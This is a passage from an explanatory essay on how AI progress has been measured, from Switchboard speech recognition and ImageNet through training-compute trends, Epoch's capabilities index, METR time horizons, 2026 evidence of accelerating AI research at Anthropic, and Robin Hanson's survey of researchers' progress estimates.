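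The following results are all on the test recordings that NIST first used in 2000:

| Year | System | Main method | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge University | Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% | not given separately |
| 2011 | Microsoft | Deep network in place of the mixtures | 16.1% | not given |
| 2015 | IBM | Recurrent and convolutional networks | 8.0% | 14.1% |
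| 2016 | Microsoft | Several such networks combined | 5.9%, later 5.8% | 11.0% |
| March 2017 | IBM | Several such networks combined | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | Several such networks combined | 5.1% | not given |
| 2021 | IBM | End-to-end network | 4.3% | not given |

IBM trained its 2015 and 2017 systems on the same 1,975 hours of speech, so the drop in its error rate from 8.0% to 5.5% came from better networks and language models.

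### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft claimed that its speech recogniser had matched people at transcribing conversation. For comparison, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the human error rate in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Researchers had long quoted a rate of 4%, but its source was a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. Microsoft already paid a contractor to transcribe speech every week, with one person writing the transcript and a second correcting it. One week the researchers included the test recordings without comment. The professionals' error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the machine's in the revised paper were 5.8% and 11.0%.

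IBM disputed the human figures. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers work independently, each listening to the audio three or four times, and a fourth, senior transcriber check the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system, at 5.5% and 10.3%, was close on Switchboard but far behind on CallHome. They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test had other conversations in the training data, which gives a recogniser an advantage it won't have with new speakers.

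Five months later, Microsoft matched the 5.1% error rate of IBM's best transcriber and announced parity again, eWeek reported in *Microsoft Researchers Set New Speech Recognition Record* (2017). There was no agreed human benchmark, which could be a professional on an ordinary working day or a team that listens to everything several times. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) asked where one should "draw the line on human effort".

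The reference transcripts also contained errors, and these were larger than the margin in dispute. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to recheck them. Most of the corrections were to contractions, because NIST's software had changed every "I'm" in the reference to "I am", whatever the speaker had said. Correcting the transcripts lowered the word error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.4% to 2.7%, and scoring "um" and "uh-huh" more fairly lowered it to 2.3%. Four paid human transcription services had error rates between 4.3% and 13% under the corrected scoring.

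People mostly lose points by leaving out stutters and filler words, so this is not a clear win for the machine. Faria and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, which is not lowered by omissions. The human services all scored about 97%, the commercial recognisers 93% to 96%, and IBM's research system 98%. IBM's system had some help, because the researchers told it where each utterance began and ended and it had trained on most of the speakers. By 2022 a research system had beaten paid transcribers on these recordings, but commercial products had not quite done so.

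Switchboard was a narrow test. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) compared a claim of human-level recognition to calling a self-driving car as good as a human driver after testing it in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Switchboard's speakers are native English speakers, mostly American, recorded with little background noise and on separate channels, so their voices never overlap. The word error rate also counts all mistakes equally, although transcribing "Tuesday" as "today" does more damage than omitting an "um".

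Recognisers have since become much better at difficult speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, over 300 times as much as the IBM systems used, and it works with many accents and in noisy rooms. But Nvidia's Canary-Qwen recogniser, released in July 2025, still had an error rate of about 10% on recorded meetings, compared with about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks, by Nvidia's own figures. Unfamiliar accents and noise louder than the speaker also raise error rates. Overlapping speech is even harder, because the program must separate the voices and work out who said what, as well as identify the words.

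### ImageNet and AlexNet

Image recognition changed in a similar way, and the change is easier to see there because one contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 with much the same task. The contest grew out of ImageNet, a database that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented in 2009. They collected millions of photographs from the internet and paid people online to check what was in them. Li thought algorithms needed far more examples, while most researchers at the time were trying to design better algorithms.

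For the main contest, the organisers picked 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog, and gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. The teams then ran their programs on photographs whose labels the organisers had kept back. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was correct. This "top-5" rule is sensible because many photographs show more than one thing.

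| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet, 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep network, 152 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Several deep networks combined |
| 2017 | 2.3% | Several deep networks combined |

The 2010 and 2011 winners worked in two stages. First, a hand-designed procedure turned each photograph into a list of numbers, for example by recording which way the edges ran in each small patch. Then a fairly simple learning program used those numbers to tell the categories apart. Only the second stage learned from the examples, and it could not recover information that the first had discarded.

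AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned both stages together. It was a convolutional network, in which a small grid of weights slides across the whole picture and detects the same pattern wherever it appears, so the network does not have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each part of the picture. Yann LeCun had trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, over twenty years earlier, but AlexNet had three things that earlier convolutional networks lacked.

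One was the labelled data. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, and a network of that size would memorise a few thousand photographs. Even 1.2 million were barely enough, so the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. They also randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training so that no unit could rely too heavily on the others.

Depth also mattered. AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights, and removing any one of the middle layers made its first guess wrong about two percentage points more often. Later winners had many more layers.

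Training the network on ordinary processors would have been impractically slow. Krizhevsky wrote software to train it on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple multiplications at once. The training took five to six days. Cheap chips like these were part of a much wider growth in the computing power available to researchers.

With additional training images, AlexNet's error rate fell to 15.3%, more than a third below the 26.2% of the 2012 runner-up. The runner-up used hand-designed features, a method that had stopped improving, and did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. By 2013 nearly all the leading teams had switched to deep networks.

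There was also a dispute over whether machines had matched humans on ImageNet. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 test images, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. A second person, who had practised less, got 12%. The 2015 winner had a lower error rate than either, but much of the difficulty for humans was in telling dog breeds apart, and a person who can't name a breed still has a great deal of knowledge about dogs that the network lacks. By 2017, 29 of the 38 teams had error rates below 5%. The benchmark was saturated, and the organisers ended the contest.

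Years of work on a single benchmark can also inflate scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at Berkeley collected new photographs by closely following the benchmark's original procedure, and found that existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. But the networks ranked in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old test had improved at least as much on the new one, so the improvement was real.

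### What a forecaster could have known in 2010

Fortner wrote that the approach of the previous two decades had "hit a dead end", and he was nearly right about that. Gaussian mixture systems improved a little more but never came near human accuracy on conversation. He was wrong to think that the next approach would have to be harder because it would need an understanding of meaning or of the brain. Allen and Greaves made the same assumption a year later. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had made it in the 1980s, when he expected that machines would take forty or fifty years to transcribe conversation and would have to analyse grammar first. In a comment on Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), he admitted that he would have bet against the result and that engineers had achieved it without any syntactic analysis.

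Specialists did not expect the change either. Another commenter there, Athanassios Protopapas, recalled being "almost laughed out of the room" at a 1996 job interview at BBN, one of the leading speech laboratories, when he said he wanted to work on neural networks for speech recognition. Xuedong Huang, who led speech research at Microsoft, wrote that he had not believed his own team could reach parity in 2016. In May 2015 IBM's researchers extrapolated from past error rates and expected human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade". The forecast came true years before the decade was up, by either company's measure of human performance, and without the several orders of magnitude more training data that the researchers thought would probably be needed.

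It would be unfair to expect a forecaster in 2010 to have predicted a 5% error rate by 2017, because neural networks had disappointed speech researchers before and the new results covered only a small set of read sentences. But those results were a reason to doubt that the flat line would continue. The flat line described what one kind of recogniser could do, so it couldn't be used to predict how soon somebody would find a better one.

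A reasonable forecast would have treated the continued use of Gaussian mixtures and their replacement by a better method as separate possibilities. For example, a forecaster in 2010 might have given a 70% chance that Gaussian mixtures would still be the best method in 2017, with an error rate of around 15%, and a 30% chance that a new method would reduce it to about 6%. The average of the two is a little over 12%, an error rate that would be unlikely in either case. Reporting only the average, or only the likelier case, would have left out the 30% chance of a large improvement.

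Still, one should not expect a breakthrough whenever progress stalls. Neural networks were out of favour in speech recognition for well over a decade before they worked, and a forecaster who bet on them in 1996 would have waited about fifteen years for the Switchboard result. Rapid progress can also mislead people, as it did some of those who extrapolated from the ImageNet results to the work of radiologists.

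## How fast capabilities have grown across many tasks

No single measure of AI ability covers 2005 to 2026. The Switchboard and ImageNet error rates each cover one task, and both tests were close to saturated before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Results on one task also do little to predict results on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that speech scores up to 2013 might have helped someone predict those of 2015, but not that reading comprehension would rise quickly after 2016. Estimating the pace of the whole field requires both data on the computing that went into models, which researchers can trace back for decades, and indices that combine many tests, which begin only around 2020.

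### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts can often estimate it from a published description. For a language model, they multiply the number of weights used for each token by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then by six, because each weight takes part in about six operations per token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

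In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates of the compute used to train 123 notable systems, some from the 1950s. Until about 2010 training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the improvement of computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies compute by 64 and the later rate by about a million. Researchers had mostly used whatever computer they had, but once deep learning worked, companies bought far more chips and ran them for longer, so training compute grew much faster than chips improved.

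Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). From AlexNet to Grok 4, training computation grew a billionfold in under thirteen years, doubling every five months. The recent figures are rough because companies no longer publish the details. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

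Minsky's 2003 speech and the Dartmouth conference took place during the period of slow growth, and Fortner wrote at the very end of it. None of these people could yet have seen growth speed up in the data.

Researchers also improved algorithmic efficiency, which means they reduced the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found in 2020 that a network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that it halved every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that are higher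 than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Over five years, halving the compute requirement every 14 months cuts it about 20-fold, while halving it every five months cuts it about 4,000-fold. This range is hard to narrow because successive models differ in size, training data and method all at once, and some improvements help only in very large models. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a middling estimate, and compute growing fourfold, developers were getting the equivalent of about twelve times as much compute each year.

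### Joining benchmarks into one index

Compute and efficiency are still only inputs. To measure ability over several years, Epoch uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, links them:

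score(*m*, *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point as capability increases, and it is steep when the questions are similarly difficult.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A, an old one, took only the easy test and got 50%, so its capability is 0. Model B got 88% on the easy test, which gives it a capability of 1 under the formula. It also got 12% on the hard test, so that test must have a difficulty of 2. Model C, a recent one, took only the hard test and got 88%, so its capability is 3. Models A and C never took the same test, but we can still calculate that they are three units apart because Model B took both. Model C would get 99.8% on the easy test, so the test is saturated for models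 this good.

With real data, a computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences on the scale matter, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. For the public index, Epoch rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

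Epoch then fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to the scores of models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points per year after it (13 to 18), though the break could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in about 80% to 90% of Epoch's resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis.

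The earlier pace is much less certain than the later one. Few models from before 2023 have scores on enough of the same tests. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, runs from 104 to 122 points, and that 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the earlier pace. Epoch left out 2019 and 2020 because only two suitable models date from those years.

The speed-up coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had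 reached 162.5.

Mathematics and programming suit this training because a computer can check the answers, and they also make up much of what the indices measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, all concentrated in those two subjects. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Its data include only about a year before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect, but the result is a reason not to assume that progress sped up on every task.

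A single capability number also doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Points also have no fixed practical value, so a gain from 140 to 150 need not be as useful as one from 130 to 140.

### Progress in hours of human work

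METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures ability in a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. It estimates a model's time horizon like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to many hours.
2. It times skilled people on them, or estimates how long they would need.
3. It has the model attempt each task and records whether it succeeds.
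4. It fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, since models usually fail more often on longer tasks.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon does not need to work for two hours. It may finish in minutes.

The table gives some time horizons that Epoch lists from METR's data, with each model's ECI. The last horizon comes from the newsletter Understanding AI and is only roughly comparable with the others, because METR had revised its tasks by then.

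| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | none | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | none | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

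METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After revising the tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the slower rate and about seventeenfold at the faster one, so projections differ greatly depending on which years they are based on.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5 despite having no lead on the ECI.

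The longest horizons are the least certain. To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that a model fails, but the best models now complete most of its tasks. The revised set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so a few chance results or wrong guesses about human time can change the estimate a lot. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and warns that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks.

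A 50% success rate is also too low for much ordinary work. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through the 50% and 80% horizons would put 95% success at tasks of about two minutes. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows that the tasks one could safely hand over can be much shorter than the headline horizon.

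### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their estimate was unusually well informed, because they spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed around fifteen staff.

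The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This speed-up is separate from the one in 2024, because METR's comparison period starts at about the time of Epoch's break.

On Epoch's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and then about 22 points a year until June 2026. But Anthropic was also catching up, since its best model was three points behind OpenAI's in September 2025. One company's progress can speed up by more than the progress of the best score across all companies.

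METR attributed most of the speed-up in October 2026, at a rough guess 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Causes other than Anthropic's use of AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the rest, the work overall would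 go only about twice as fast.

Code output raises a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate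 the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

The findings have prompted much stronger claims. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, suggests from a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, might be less than a year away. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A doubling of pace while people still direct the work is weak evidence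 about what would happen without them.

### The case that progress is slower than it looks

One objection concerns the shape of the curve. In 2026 critics argued in a paper that METR's time horizons also fit a curve that is flattening out. An exponential keeps doubling, while a logistic curve rises towards a ceiling *L*:

*H*(*t*) = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Long before its midpoint *t*₀, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential, so data from the early years cannot reveal whether there is a ceiling. As the critics say, a good exponential fit does not prove that the doubling will continue. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so if the midpoint had already passed when the best horizon was about five hours, in late 2025, the ceiling would have to be below ten hours. Within three months, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was above ten hours.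 That estimate is too uncertain to rule out such an early midpoint, and a higher ceiling remains possible, but there is little sign yet that growth is slowing.

A bigger worry is that higher benchmark scores may not mean more useful work. Second Thoughts recalls that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers also sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't help with real problems.

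METR's own experiments provide some of the best evidence for this view. In early 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a few similar tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Most of METR's time-horizon tasks are also scored automatically, so a long horizon may overstate how much work a model can complete to a professional standard.

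Newer models probably do better. METR tried to repeat the experiment, but by early 2026 many programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considered it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. It called its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, because the programmers AI helped most were probably the ones who refused.

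AI progress up to 2025 was modest when measured by its effects on the economy. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or working hours through 2024. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. In mid-2025 just under a tenth of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, though the share has risen since. Slow adoption could explain these results just as easily as slow research, and the results mostly concern models that developers have since replaced.

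Spending has grown much faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, because customers have to pay. But the growth rate rose partly because the faster-growing company came to make up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If four-fifths of revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and the remaining fifth grows tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company has sped up. Revenue therefore shows that demand is growing very fast, but it is weaker evidence that the technology is improving faster than before.

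### Three announcements of a slowdown

Since 2022, several people have said that progress was slowing or about to stop. Unlike Minsky's complaint, these claims can be compared with indices that cover the years before and after they were made.

In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that making networks larger had helped them predict text better but had not made them reliably truthful or able to reason, and that the returns from making them larger might already be diminishing. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI.

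If a wall means that abilities stop improving, Marcus was wrong. OpenAI's best model that month, GPT-3.5, had an ECI of about 119 and a time horizon of about 30 seconds. A year later, GPT-4 had an ECI of about 126 and a time horizon of a few minutes. GPT-5 later reached 150 and over two hours. The 2022 score is very uncertain, but the gain since then is much larger than that uncertainty. Marcus has a better case on reliability, since models still make things up, and he can point out that the fastest gains came after developers stopped relying on size alone. But reasoning models are still deep neural networks, trained by a different method, so they do not support a claim about deep learning as a whole.

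Progress slowed soon afterwards, and the highest ECI rose by less than 1.5 points from March 2023 to early April 2024. In April 2024, the same month as Epoch's break, Marcus wrote that language models were reaching a point of diminishing returns, which was a reasonable description of the previous year.

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

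These reports were largely right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137 on the ECI, five points below o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. AI progress in general was not slowing, although many readers took the reports to mean that it was. Between September and December 2024, OpenAI's best score rose from about 136 to 142, one of the fastest gains on record. Anyone who forecast the field from pre-training alone made much the same mistake as Fortner did with Gaussian mixtures. Bengio and his co-authors reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025, largely without bigger training runs.

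GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation. Many users were disappointed, and commentators asked whether AI had hit a wall. The improvement over OpenAI's previous flagship, o3, was modest. The ECI score rose from 147 to 150, and the time horizon from about an hour and a half to two and a quarter hours. But o3 was less than four months old, and at 15 points a year, the expected ECI gain over that time was just under five points. GPT-5 was therefore perhaps slightly behind the trend, by less than the margin of error. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, the model its name invited people to compare it with.

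Progress over the following year did not support the disappointment either. The highest ECI rose another 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, a rate of almost exactly 15 a year. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) plausibly explains why so many people thought otherwise. Existing models already did well on the average ChatGPT query, such as a request for a film to watch, so most users had little chance to notice improvements. The largest gains were in programs that write software, which most of these people never used.

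## Robin Hanson's survey: how far in twenty years

No index of combined benchmarks covers the two decades before deep learning. The closest thing to a measurement of the whole field in that period is a survey by the economist Robin Hanson. Between 2012 and 2017, he asked researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human ability. Most said 5% to 10%. He inferred that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

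Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, but he worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. When he presented a paper on probability at the field's main conference in 1991, someone asked how it could be AI, since it used mathematics. In August 2012 he attended the conference that probability specialists had founded to have somewhere to publish, and by then nobody in AI objected to mathematics. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the areas related to probability had covered 5–10% of the distance in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he thought one could even speak of a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed, so he began asking experts in other subfields:

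| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not reported |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not reported |
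| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not reported |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not reported |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large datasets | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
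| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not reported |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not reported |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet many conditions at once, as when scheduling school classes without clashes. Peter Norvig, who had defended statistical translation at Dartmouth, agreed with Cardie and Faltings in 2014 but gave no percentage. He said speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but deeper question answering still had far to go.

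Nobody who answered in 2012 reported any acceleration, and the four people who did report it all answered in 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault placed it in the previous few years, when deep learning was spreading. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* states at the start that only one respondent saw acceleration, but its table lists all four.

Hanson wanted people to judge a field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because a survey of areas picked in hindsight for their success would exaggerate progress. Someone who asked in 2017 about labelling photographs, for instance, would have been told that the problem was nearly solved, but labelling photographs was only one part of what researchers in 1997 meant by computer vision. The rule guards against that bias, but it largely leaves out work that was unfashionable at the start of the period, and nobody in Hanson's sample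 answered about neural networks.

### From 5% to 380 years

If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, so 380 years remain. The remaining time is 180 years for an answer of 10%, 80 years for Cardie's answer of 20%, and more than 1,980 years for any answer under 1%.

Now suppose that the yearly rate of progress doubles every five years. Call the progress of the first five years one unit. The next three five-year periods bring two, four and eight units, so the 5% consists of 15 units and the whole distance of 300. After *T* years the field has covered 2^(*T*/5) − 1 units, and it reaches 300 when

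*T* = 5 × log₂(301) ≈ 41 years.

Twenty of those years have already passed, so about 21 remain. The same answer of 5% therefore gives 380 years or 21, depending on the curve. Slower acceleration gives dates in between:

| Yearly rate of progress | Share of the 5% that came in the second decade | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 59% | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 67% | 39 |
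| Doubles every 5 years | 80% | 21 |

Hanson asked about acceleration to find out which curve applied, and the 2012 replies are evidence against the steepest one. A researcher would probably notice if four-fifths of the past twenty years' progress had come in the last ten. But a researcher would probably struggle to tell from memory whether the second decade had brought 50% of the progress or 59%, and that difference cuts the remaining time from 380 years to 68. "No noticeable acceleration" is thus compatible with dates in the 2080s as well as the 2390s.

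On the steepest curve, a field's progress would also look unimpressive for most of the time. The field would have covered only 21% of the distance ten years after the survey, and would reach the halfway point about five years before the end.

### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts put a version of the question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 survey, whose main questions asked for dates. Respondents named the subfield in which they had worked longest and considered three levels: where it stood when they started, where it stood now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human ability at its tasks. They then said what fraction of the way from the first level to the last the subfield had come. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (the initials stand for human-level AI) extrapolated 107 of the answers in a straight line and counted the years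 left from 2020. It treated Hanson's answers in the same way:

| Group | Answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 people | 372 |

The last figure is what a 5% answer from 2012 gives, 380 years less the eight that had passed by 2020.

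Hanson suggested the split by experience in a February 2020 email, because he had questioned only people with at least twenty years in their field. Experience accounts for part of the gap, but the 142-year figure comes from eight people and is still well under half of 372 years.

Veterans may give longer estimates because they are harder to impress, or because newcomers overrate what they have just seen. Acceleration alone would have a similar effect. In the field whose rate of progress doubles every five years, a veteran at the twenty-year point reports 5% progress in twenty years, which extrapolates in a straight line to another 380 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover nearly 3% of the distance that remained then, which extrapolates to about 178 years. Both reports are accurate, but the estimates are far above the true answer of 21 years. In the 2016 survey,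 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield had been faster in the second half of their time there.

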